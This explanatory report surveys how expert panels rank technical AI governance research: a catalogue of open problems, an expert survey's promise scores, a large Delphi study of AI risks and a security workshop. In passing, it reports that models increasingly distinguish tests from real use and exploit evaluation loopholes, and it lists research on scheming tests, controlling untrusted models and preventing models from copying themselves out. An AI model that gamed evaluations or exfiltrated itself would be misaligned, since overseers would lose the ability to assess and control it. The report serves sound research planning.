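# How expert panels set near-term technical research priorities for AI governance

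## What technical AI governance is and why its research needs ranking

AI governance is the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence. Much of it is law and politics, but some of it depends on tools, such as tests that reveal dangerous capabilities or ways to check which data and chips a developer used. Technical AI governance is the work of building and analysing these tools. Governments want many more of them than anyone has the money and staff to build, so governments, funders and laboratories ask expert panels, which are organised groups of specialists, to judge collectively what should come first.

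### A duty to test without an agreed test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation includes adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. A Code of Practice gives more detail on this duty. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), companies that sign the code base their go/no-go decisions on whether they deem the systemic risks acceptable.

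A developer about to release a model might have to show that it would not give a novice real help with, say, a biological weapon, and would need to know which test is enough to show this. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to determine what counts as state of the art, or how to decide between competing claims. Official technical standards might have filled this gap, but the European Commission delayed them to try out the Code first, according to the MLex article *EU's wait-and-see approach*.

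Enforcement powers are much further along. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), officials who evaluate a model can demand as much access to it as the developer's own employees have. In urgent cases, they can keep it off the market on a preliminary finding of infringement. In the United States, OpenAI limited an early version of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess its capabilities, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

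Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) found in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that some risks had no evaluations yet, even though several jurisdictions already required them. Where tests do exist, a clean result is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the dangerous ability or the testers may have failed to draw it out. A test of behaviour can therefore only set a lower bound on the harm a model could do. Testers also cannot try every input. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has about 10^94 possible inputs of just 20 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), more than the roughly 10^80 particles in the observable universe.

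Newer models are also harder to evaluate. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

### What the field covers

Reuel and colleagues define technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". "Technical" refers to the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields. The definition depends on the purpose of the work, so it covers a method that lets an outsider check a developer's safety claims, but not a training method that makes a model safer, which is AI safety research. Reuel and colleagues concede that the boundary is unclear in places, most of all in security.

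They describe three uses for such work. It can identify where action is needed. For example, researchers who track progress in AI video generation can better predict the risk from deepfakes and warn lawmakers. It can also help policymakers choose between options, since technical details may determine whether a registration scheme works better than a disclosure rule, or checks before release work better than penalties afterwards. Finally, it can strengthen those options by providing ways to enforce them. If auditors could test a model thoroughly while seeing only its inputs and outputs, a regulator could hold a developer to a safety requirement without first forcing it to open its systems. The European case falls mostly under this last use, because the duty is already law but the tools to enforce it are missing.

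Reuel and colleagues organised the open problems in a grid of capacities and targets. Capacities are what people need to be able to do to govern AI, and targets are the parts of an AI system they act on. Four capacities (assessment, access, verification and security) cross with four targets (data, computing hardware, models and deployment) to make sixteen cells. Two more capacities apply to all the targets. Operationalization turns principles and laws into concrete technical requirements, and ecosystem monitoring tracks where AI is heading and how it affects the world. The whole grid contains 38 problem areas and 101 example research questions. The table gives one problem area from each of the sixteen cells.

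| | Data | Computing hardware | Models | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessment** | Finding problematic data | Classifying what chips are computing | Reliable evaluations | Measuring effects on users and society |
| **Access** | Letting outsiders study datasets without breaching privacy | Computing power for researchers outside industry | Letting outsiders study models | Access to records of real use |
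| **Verification** | Proving what data a model learned from | Proving where a chip is | Proving claims about a model's properties | Recognising AI-generated content |
| **Security** | Preventing extraction of training data | Tamper-proof hardware | Preventing theft of models | Models that resist malicious modification |

The cell for access to models is one example. An outside tester usually gets "black-box" access, which means sending inputs and reading outputs. These tests can mislead because they reveal little about where a flaw comes from. "White-box" access exposes the model's internals, but the developer then has to worry about theft and misuse. Many arrangements lie in between, and nobody knows well how much each one helps the auditor or burdens the developer. One proposal is to run the audit inside protected hardware, so that the auditor can test the model without seeing its unencrypted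 parameters. A good version would be easy for the developer to set up, create no new security holes, and hide the model from the auditor and the audit from the developer. Reuel and colleagues found early protocols for this but no established practice.

Verifying training data is a different problem, because even if an auditor finds nothing wrong with a dataset, the developer may have trained the model on another one. A protocol from 2023 lets a developer prove that a model resulted from training on a particular dataset, but it has serious gaps. It can miss small additions of harmful data, which are enough to plant a backdoor. It does not work when the data are not fully known before training starts, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. It also requires the developer to hand over the training data, code and model, which developers guard most closely.

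One problem in the hardware column is finding out where a chip is. The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips, but Reuel and colleagues found no way to know a chip's location or owner once it had left the country. One idea is to have the chip answer signals from trusted servers at known locations. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. Another idea is to set a computing puzzle that only a large number of chips in one place could finish in time, which would show that the buyer had not resold them piecemeal.

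### Why tools alone will not do

Reuel and colleagues caution against "techno-solutionism", the habit of relying on technical fixes for problems that are partly about values and power, because such fixes can escape democratic oversight and create new problems. For example, hardware that lets a regulator see who is training very large models could also let a government spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate purposes. Some of the goals also conflict, such as giving broad access to a model and keeping it secure. Some questions have no technical answer, such as how to include the countries that AI affects in decisions about it.

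Their warning applies to the European case too. If a law requires products to pass a safety test before sale but the available tests are weak, the products may be no safer, and the public may believe that they are. Reuel and colleagues still think that progress on the technical problems would strengthen governance overall. But their warning limits what a ranking of tools can mean, because a panel that compares only tools has not considered whether a treaty or a larger inspectorate would do more good than any of them.

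### Why a catalogue is not a set of priorities

The grid doesn't show a funder which research to fund. Reuel and colleagues call it an incomplete catalogue, take no position on whether the proposals behind it are desirable, and make no claims about whether solutions are feasible. That is reasonable for an overview of a field, but it leaves out how much a solution would reduce harm (its importance) and how much progress a given amount of money and time would produce (its tractability), which are the two things a funder most needs to know.

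Counting the problems in each area is no substitute for ranking them. The grid has ten problem areas under security and five under access, but that does not mean security deserves twice the effort. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reject this kind of inference for their own, newer catalogue. They argue that many problems become visible only after a good deal of work, so a short list may mark an area that researchers barely understand. They sort their problems by whether the obstacle is a lack of scientific agreement, a conflict with established risk management or a failure to carry out what everyone agrees on, and they name who is best placed to act. This helps readers find a suitable problem, but it does not rank the problems by priority.

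The grid is a product of expert judgement. Reuel and colleagues first searched two academic databases for work on technical AI governance and found no matching titles or abstracts. They then searched more widely, drafted a scheme, asked five experts to criticize it, and revised it through interviews and focus groups with more than 30 researchers and practitioners. They acknowledge that there is no ground truth to test the result against. Any ranking of the entries therefore adds a second layer of judgement.

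Technical AI governance research needs ranking because skilled people and money are limited. Reuel and colleagues recommend problems to readers by background, and they list cryptographers for all three of the problems described above: access to models, proof of training data and chip location. A cryptographer who works on one of them for two years cannot spend that time on the others. Britain's AI institute had £100 million, with funding secured until 2030, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*. That is a lot for a research body, but it also has to cover testing new models and a good deal of international coordination.

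Research also needs ranking because some of it has a deadline. The EU began to enforce its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, whether or not the tests were ready. Some problems also have to wait until others are solved. In one scheme that Reuel and colleagues discuss, a user could check that the model answering a question is the same one that auditors examined, because both would run inside protected hardware that issues matching certificates. The scheme is of little use until that hardware is secure and cheap enough to run at scale, so funding the certificates first may be premature.

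### Who supplies the evidence and who does the ranking

The institutions around these choices are young. At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, governments commissioned an international review of the science, and AI laboratories made voluntary commitments on testing. A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a statement of intent on cooperation between national AI safety institutes. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), technical experts from nine countries and the EU were due to hold the institutes' first network meeting in San Francisco that November. Reuel and colleagues first released their catalogue in 2024 and published the journal version in 2025.

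The review that governments commissioned at Bletchley became the *International AI Safety Report*, which serves as a shared evidence base. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and more than 30 people write it. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers keep full discretion over the text. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The report sets out what researchers know and where the gaps are, but makes no specific policy recommendations. A panel setting research priorities can learn from it that pre-deployment testing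 is getting harder, but not how much of a budget testing should get.

AI safety institutes, some now called security institutes, are more directly involved in the work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes describes its members as technical organisations that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to address them. According to the Centre for Future Generations' comparison, the British and American institutes both test models before and after release, do basic safety research and help to set standards. The institutes therefore use priority lists as well as contribute to them. Reuel and colleagues urged them to do more technical governance research of their own, beyond evaluations. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that institutes could specialise, some in incident response and others in technical testing.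 Specialising would require some agreement on which jobs matter and who should do them.

Panels reach such judgements in several ways. In a survey, organisers put the same questions to many specialists separately and pool the answers, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy did with 53 specialists in 2025. A Delphi study is an anonymous survey in several rounds, in which the experts see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. In a scored workshop, a smaller group discusses a list of options and scores each against set criteria. In a consensus conference, the organisers revise a text until the participants broadly accept it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on the *International AI Safety Report*, was produced this way. In a commissioned meeting, a government body or a funder picks the question, and the specialists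 it convenes report back. Surveys, Delphi studies and scored workshops can all rank research areas, whereas a consensus text usually records what everyone could accept, so the funder still has to choose among the items.

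## Surveys and Delphi panels that score priorities

The most direct way to rank research areas is to have specialists score each one and average the scores. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues did this in *Expert Survey* (2025) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Until then, funders had only unranked overviews, such as Reuel and colleagues' catalogue. Part of the method came from a 2023 survey in which Schuett and co-authors at the Centre for the Governance of AI similarly pooled expert opinion to find high-priority governance practices.

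The IAPS survey covers "AI reliability and security", which overlaps with technical AI governance but is broader. Tamper-proof chips and tests of dangerous capabilities belong to both fields. The survey also includes ways of training a model to behave well, which Reuel and colleagues count as safety research.

### How IAPS chose the areas and the experts

O'Brien and colleagues started from Anwar and co-authors' 2024 review of open safety problems in large language models, and added material from Reuel and colleagues' catalogue and a market report on AI assurance. They kept technical areas that dealt with a model or its immediate surroundings, such as the hardware it runs on and the software that monitors it, and left out policy research and work on social factors. In late October and November 2024 they went through the draft list with about 15 experts, one at a time, and added, cut and reworded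 areas on their advice. In December they piloted the survey questions with a small group. The finished list had 105 areas in 20 categories. The team acknowledges that compiling it took a good deal of subjective judgement, and respondents later proposed 16 directions that it had missed.

The team picked key papers for each area and invited their first authors, some co-authors and other specialists. They wrote to 470 people on 21 December 2024 and to another 45 in February, when some categories still had few answers. By 4 March 2025, 53 of the 515 (about 10%) had rated at least one area. Of the 43 who described themselves, about half worked in academia and 84% gave computer science or machine learning as their main expertise. Only one worked mainly for a government, so the officials who would use many of these tools hardly took part.

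This way of recruiting brings in people who know the work, but the few people scoring a subject may include someone who wrote a leading paper on it. The survey was anonymous, so the team could not check whether respondents favoured their own fields.

### What the promise score measures

Each respondent chose one or more of the 20 categories and then saw every area in those categories, with a short description of each. For each area, they rated their agreement with two statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They could also answer "I don't know" or skip the area.

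The statement on importance was that solving an area's "core challenges" and putting the solutions into practice "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The statement on tractability was that an extra "targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's problems. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each statement and multiplied the two averages:

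promise score = mean importance × mean tractability

The score ranges from 1 to 25. Because it is a product, two equal ratings give a higher score than two unequal ratings with the same sum. For example, an area with two 4s scores 16, while one with a 5 and a 3 scores 15.

The answers measure how strongly respondents agree, not the size of an effect. A respondent who is sure that an area would significantly reduce severe harm gives it a 5, whether it would prevent one large accident or a hundred. A score of 20 therefore does not mean twice the benefit of a score of 10.

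The order depends slightly on how the team numbered the answers. When importance is multiplied by tractability, research into how language models reason (5 for importance, 3.5 for tractability) comes just ahead of evaluation methodology (4.14 and 4.2), by 17.5 to 17.4. If the same answers were numbered from 0 to 4, evaluation methodology would come out ahead, by 10.06 to 10.

### The top of the ranking

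The table lists the 15 areas that O'Brien and colleagues published as the most promising. The numbers in brackets show how many people rated each area.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
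| 3 | Tests of whether models deceive, scheme, persuade or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of cyberattack and defence abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Metrics and tests for groups of agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
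| 8 | Security of multi-agent systems | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 9 | Measuring cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |
| 11 | Safety of interactions between agents | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.63 |
| 12 | How language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
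| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 14 | Evaluation methodology and metrics | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) | 17.40 |
| 15 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |

The team counts six of the top ten areas as aimed at better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Some of these areas overlap. The fifth- and ninth-ranked areas both involve testing what a model could do in a cyberattack, so a list that combined them would have given the subject one place in the top ten instead of two.

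O'Brien and colleagues also say that their result corroborates the survey by Schuett and co-authors, in which experts also rated dangerous-capability evaluations highly. The support is indirect because the earlier survey covered governance practices, not research priorities. An expert can believe that companies should run such tests without believing that another $10 million of research would improve them much.

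All six areas on interactions between AI agents ranked in the top 18, which the team interprets as a sign of growing concern about multi-agent systems. But between five and seven people rated each area, and they were probably mostly the same people, because respondents rated whole categories. The high ranks may therefore reflect one small group's opinion of its own field. The same problem affects every comparison between categories, since a field can rank higher simply because its raters give higher scores.

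The theory of deep learning scored poorly, and the study of how training algorithms search for good solutions came last, with a score of 4.67. Only three people rated it, but they had chosen the category because it matched their expertise. Specialists have little reason to understate the importance of their own subject, so their low marks are in one way more convincing than the high marks elsewhere. The marks show only that three people who know the theory doubt it would do much to prevent severe harm, not that it is poor science.

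In written comments, some respondents raised concerns about priorities that had scored highly. One feared that better forecasting of new AI abilities would also help to advance them, which could offset the safety benefit. Respondents wanted more money for monitoring AI agents, but they noted that the tools resemble ordinary surveillance and said funders should prefer arrangements outside direct government control. Another concern was that researchers looking for hidden abilities may find the ones they already suspect and miss those that nobody has thought of.

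### About five ratings per area

The 53 respondents produced 546 assessments, an average of 5.2 for each of the 105 areas, but coverage was uneven. Sixteen people rated the search for hidden abilities, while only three rated the importance of the top-ranked area. All three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, the area's mean importance would have fallen from 5 to 4.33 and its promise score from 21.25 to about 18.4, which would have put it in sixth place.

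Even the ranks of areas with more raters are uncertain. Monitoring of AI agents ranked fourth, with a score of 19.7 from nine people who agreed unusually closely. A rough calculation from the published variances gives a 95% range of about 17 to 22.5, assuming that the nine are a random sample and that their two ratings are independent. That range covers first to sixteenth place among the published scores, so it is more reasonable to place the area somewhere near the top than to call it fourth.

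O'Brien and colleagues ranked only 76 of the 105 areas, because the other 29 had two or fewer ratings on at least one question. This excluded every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models. Accountability is the most serious loss for AI governance, because it included tools for auditing AI systems, methods for tracing a text to the model that generated it, and software for checking legal compliance. A funder who reads only the top 15 could easily mistake the absence of these areas for a low score. Tests of how well AI can do AI research also had too few ratings, although the other three areas in the same category ranked second, third and fifth.

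The published top 15 also contains a slip. The team says it kept only areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions, but the areas ranked 11th and 12th averaged 3.86 and 3.5 for tractability. Exactly 15 areas in the full results meet the cutoff. They include the areas ranked 16th (transparency and communication between agents) and 19th (aligning AI with several value systems at once) instead of those two. The scores are so close that the swap matters little. Still, a reader of the published list would think that research into how language models reason is a good use of $10 million over two years, when the team's results also place it among the areas that are important but hard.

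### Important areas that $10 million would not solve

The team published a separate list of areas with high importance and much lower tractability. Access control and interface hardening (restricting who and what can reach a model's parameters) had the widest gap, averaging 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. It would have tied for third on importance alone, but it ranked 44th by promise score.

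Several others on the list also concern security. Supply-chain integrity, or checking that nobody has tampered with the hardware and software behind a model, scored 4.57 and 3.00. Protecting a model's parameters and encryption keys scored 4.50 and 3.25. Confidential computing, where protected hardware processes data that even the machine's operator cannot read, scored 4.57 and 3.43. Preventing a model from copying itself to outside machines scored 4.00 and 2.75. The list also includes work on understanding models in depth, such as eliciting latent knowledge (4.25 and 3.25), which means finding out what a model has learned that does not appear in its answers.

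O'Brien and colleagues conclude that these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years, and recommend that governments fund them. This is plausible for security engineering, which often requires new hardware and cooperation between many firms. But the respondents, who were doubtful about $10 million over two years, never rated a larger sum. The survey therefore cannot show whether they would have had more faith in $100 million over five years or thought that money was not the main obstacle.

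The survey is also weak evidence about which areas lack money. IAPS's summary page for its *Expert Survey* describes dangerous-capability tests, oversight tools and multi-agent work as "currently undercapitalized relative to risk", but neither rating question covered current spending. The written comments are more direct evidence, as five of the 31 respondents who favoured these approaches named a lack of funding for top talent as the main bottleneck.

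The team also highlights that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. This is not very surprising, because the average respondent rated about ten areas, in fields they had chosen themselves.

### Where the respondents agreed and disagreed

O'Brien and colleagues measured disagreement by the variance of the ratings, which is close to zero when everyone gives similar answers. Raters agreed most on finding hidden abilities, with a combined variance of 0.29 across the two questions. Multi-agent security, the validation of interpretability methods, evaluation methodology and the monitoring of AI agents followed. All five are in the published top 15, so the raters scored these areas highly and gave them similar scores.

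Respondents disagreed most about building AI systems whose safety people can formally verify (combined variance 2.80, twelve respondents). Analysing the features and circuits inside models came next, at 2.56. Four of the ten most disputed areas concern hardware and infrastructure: data-centre security, tamper-proofing, monitoring built into chips, and specialised chips for computing on encrypted data. Some of these could one day help inspectors verify what a developer is doing.

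An area's average rating can conceal very different opinions. Tamper-proofing received seven ratings for importance, with a mean of 3.57 and a variance of 1.95. Both 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 1 and 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 2, 2 would produce these figures. In the first set, one person thinks the area is nearly useless and most of the others support it to some degree. In the second, three people strongly support it and the other four are neutral or opposed. A funder might want to know how opinions were divided, and why, before deciding that the area is of middling importance.

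The team lists the small sample and uneven coverage as limitations and asks readers to treat the results as "directional". It also warns that machine-learning academics may have skewed the ratings towards topics popular in their field, that the two-year and $10 million limits disadvantage long-term work, and that the field was already changing. By the time the report came out, new problems had emerged with reasoning models, which work through a question at length before answering. For future editions, the team suggests paying respondents, asking them to state their own fields, and holding follow-up interviews or workshops to learn the reasons for their ratings.

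### How a Delphi study works

Unlike a single survey, a Delphi study has several rounds, often two or three, which let respondents learn what the others think without meeting. After each round, the organisers send everyone a summary of the ratings and the written reasons, with the names removed. Because nobody knows who wrote what, a well-known professor's argument should count for no more than anyone else's. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an experiment with the method in 1963, long before modern AI.

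Organisers can use a Delphi panel to find disagreements rather than build agreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a two-round "Policy Delphi" on the future of European AI governance, held in mid-2024. In it, 29 European experts rated statements about the future for feasibility, desirability and importance, and explained their answers. The first round was meant to expose the issues that divided them most, such as gaps in EU rules and the role of citizens in governance. Few people from industry answered, which matters for questions about the burden on companies.

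Organisers who do look for agreement define it in different ways. One common measure is the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the ratings. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) reports a Delphi study on teaching and values that used this measure. The experts agreed on 29 of 48 items by the second round, and on two more in the third, after the organisers added concrete examples. For one of these two, on diversity as a resource, the interquartile range fell from 1.5 to zero. The clearer wording may have brought the experts together as much as the exchange of opinions did.

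### The 2026 study of 272 experts

In late 2025, researchers from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland carried out the largest recent Delphi study on AI. Its 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content and fraud to weapons and the concentration of power. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results in June 2026.

The researchers recruited experts from their own database, through referrals and by self-nomination. Participants needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial publications. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly, 163 (20%) completed the survey, about twice the IAPS rate. In all, 214 of the 272 panellists finished all three rounds. Panellists rated the severity of a risk only if they claimed expertise in it, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the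 lack of transparency in AI systems. Even the smallest group was more than twice the size of the largest in the IAPS survey.

The panellists came from 37 countries, but of the 211 who gave their region, 43% were in North America and 36% in Europe. Another 8% were in Asia and 7% in Oceania, while three people were from Latin America and two from Africa. This imbalance affects the assessment of some risks more than others. For example, one panellist expected AI's unequal performance to most harm speakers of less widely documented languages and countries with little digital infrastructure, and few people on the panel would know those conditions at first hand. Only nine panellists worked for a leading AI company and 12 for a government.

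For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030. The table defines these levels for two of the scale's ten types of harm.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Up to $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
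| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

This format lets experts express uncertainty. Someone who puts 50 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and 20 on "catastrophic" gives an expected severity of 3.7 and a 20% chance of catastrophe. The MIT team first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion in the pilot because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. IAPS used $10 billion as its threshold for severe harm, so the two panels had very different disasters in mind. For deaths, the MIT team's catastrophic level is 10,000 times the IAPS threshold.

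The experts made each estimate twice, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The team kept these descriptions short because it feared that details, such as a level of spending, would influence the answers. As a result, each expert may have imagined a different set of policies.

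### What the panel concluded

The five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics (companies or countries racing each other), weapons and cyberattacks, power concentration, and false information. Their scores were close. Weapons and cyberattacks averaged 3.49 on the five-point scale, power concentration 3.47, and false information 3.44.

The estimated chances of catastrophe differ more. Under business as usual, the average estimate was 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks (95% interval 15.1 to 27.5%), 18.0% for power concentration (12.1 to 24.8%), and 12.8% for false information (8.9 to 18.1%). The intervals overlap, so the order is uncertain here too. The intervals come from bootstrapping, or redrawing the experts' answers at random many times to see how far the average moves. This shows how much the average depends on which experts were on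 the panel, but it can't detect errors that most of them share. An average can also hide disagreement. If nine experts say 10% and one says 90%, the average is 18%. The team found that its experts disagreed most sharply about catastrophic outcomes.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average estimated chance of catastrophe above 10%. With pragmatic mitigations, five remained above 10%: three at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two at 11% (inequality and power concentration). None of the 24 fell below 5%. These figures do not combine into an overall chance of catastrophe, because one event could belong to several categories and the team did not ask for a joint estimate.

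The experts do not always make clear how much of this harm they blame on AI. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's post, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of AI alone. If they barely changed, AI might simply have become associated with dangers that existed before it. Some of the panellists' reasoning supports the question. One expert on false information spread the catastrophic level of $100 billion evenly over five years, giving $20 billion a year, and argued that worldwide losses from scams were already well above that. Those losses count as an AI catastrophe only if AI is responsible for most of them.

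Another panellist raised the same problem with a medical example. Some formulas for estimating kidney function overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who then miss transplants and may die waiting. The panellist asked whether all of these deaths should count as harm, or only those that the most plausible alternative would have prevented. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the patients' insurance does not cover. The survey's instructions did not settle this, so two experts who agreed on every fact could have given different ratings.

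When the researchers asked panellists to name up to three top concerns, the answers were scattered. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the panel chose them. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but 20th by severity. Panellists could choose from all 24 risks for this question, including those outside their expertise, which may explain part of the difference.

In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham reports that Slattery, one of the study's co-authors, presented the results as what experts consider "worth paying attention to now" and not as a prediction.

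### How opinions moved between rounds

The first round took place in September 2025 and the others in October and November. Before revising their answers, experts saw charts of the group's ratings and could read the anonymous comments. An AI-generated summary appeared above the comments, so the experts learned about one another's views partly through a language model.

Besides severity, the panel rated how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. Some experts changed these ratings and gave written reasons. One raised governments and regulators to "highly responsible" for AI that performs unequally across groups, arguing that only they can set binding standards. Another raised AI users to "extremely vulnerable" to privacy loss, reasoning that users cannot see or control what happens to the data they enter. Others refused to change their ratings,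 including one who insisted that every group is at least highly vulnerable to false information because none has a reliable way to check facts. This panellist acknowledged that the rating might not match the consensus.

Later rounds often change few answers. In the education study, 87.8% of individual ratings stayed the same between the second and third rounds. High stability may mean that the experts had thought the matter through or that they did not look at it again. The MIT team automatically filled in each expert's earlier answers to save time, which makes it hard to tell which explanation is right.

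The team declared a consensus on vulnerability or responsibility only when at least 90% of ratings were within one point of the median and most were exactly on it. The experts reached consensus in 81% of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable" but in only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". The team did not test for consensus on severity, so even after three rounds of discussion, the ranking of risks is an average of opinions that may differ widely, rather than an agreed list.

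### Why a ranking of risks is not yet a ranking of research

The researchers asked how bad each risk is, who is exposed to it and who should deal with it, but not which measures would work or what they would cost. Considering effectiveness and cost can change priorities considerably. In the IAPS results, access control ranked near the top for importance but in the middle of the list once respondents had considered what $10 million would achieve.

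In the pragmatic scenario, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by 10 percentage points to 7%, and that from weapons and cyberattacks fell by nine points to 12%. A large fall might mean that experts consider a risk easy to reduce. The team gives two other possible explanations: measures are already under way, or a higher starting figure leaves more room to fall. The study's design cannot separate these explanations. Since nobody specified the measures, the fall cannot be credited to any particular tool, let alone to research that has yet to produce one.

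Some high-ranking risks may also have no technical solution. The MIT panel put the concentration of power in its top five risks, but the MIT team argues that this risk arises from market structure and that the remedies lie in areas such as competition policy and labour protection. IAPS included technical methods for reducing the concentration of power in its list of 105 areas, but too few people rated them to produce a score. A funder therefore can't learn from either study whether technical research could help.

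Risks and research areas do not match one to one. Tests for biological, cyber and deceptive abilities all address one risk, dangerous capabilities. Better protection of a model's parameters could reduce several risks, so it might deserve funding even if none of them ranked first. Competitive dynamics is even harder to match to a research area, because much of its harm comes through other risks on the list. Slattery told Burnham that it is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

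The MIT team proposes a further Delphi study in which experts would rate possible measures for effectiveness and tractability. IAPS asked roughly five people per area the same question. The new study would ask a much larger panel, whose members could read one another's reasons before giving their final ratings.

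## Workshops that score importance against effort

In a workshop, specialists can propose options, merge overlapping ones and hear why others disagree, whereas survey respondents can rate only the options that the organisers send them. Workshop panels are much smaller, however. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) documents one such workshop in enough detail for readers to recalculate parts of it. Most of its twelve authors worked for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, or for RAND, an American research organisation.

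The panel's subject was AI security, which includes protecting models from theft, testing whether models make cyberattacks easier, and containing AI agents that might turn against their operators. It covers some technical AI governance, such as protocols for auditing developers, and some policy, such as a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing models. The panel therefore had to weigh tools against government measures, unlike the respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey, which left out policy research.

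### How the panel built and scored its list

The organisers invited 30 senior specialists to scoping interviews and spoke to five: an American official, a British official, one person from industry and two from nonprofits. Nobody recorded the hour-long interviews. Two researchers searched the notes for recurring ideas, which informed a first list of 60 projects.

Fourteen people then attended the workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They had received the agenda, background material, the 60 projects and scoring instructions beforehand. Pre-reading gives everyone the same starting point and saves time during the workshop, but it also steers people towards what is already on the list. The participants brainstormed further projects, and the researchers merged duplicates into a single list of 68. This was only eight more than the first list, so most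 of what the panel ranked probably came from the organisers' draft.

The organisers split the participants into small discussion groups that mixed sectors and expertise. Each group had a trained facilitator and a separate notetaker, and all the facilitators followed the same guide. This makes it harder for one person to dominate and keeps the groups comparable. The event ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Officials can therefore speak more freely, but outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether a project's support came mainly from companies that would sell it.

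Participants scored each project's importance from 1 to 5 on their own before explaining their reasoning to their group. This order prevents a persuasive colleague from influencing the scores, but it also means that a good argument can't change them unless participants can revise their scores, as in a Delphi study. Gekker and colleagues do not mention revisions at this stage.

Seven other experts, out of about 20 whom the organisers invited, rated how much effort each project would take. All seven knew AI and cybersecurity, and four also had experience in AI policy and national security. Each scored the projects in a video call with a facilitator, who could explain the definitions but not offer opinions. Using separate people helps because someone who loves a project may underestimate the work it needs. But the calls lasted about an hour, including an introduction to the scoring guide, so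 a person who rated all 68 projects had less than a minute for each.

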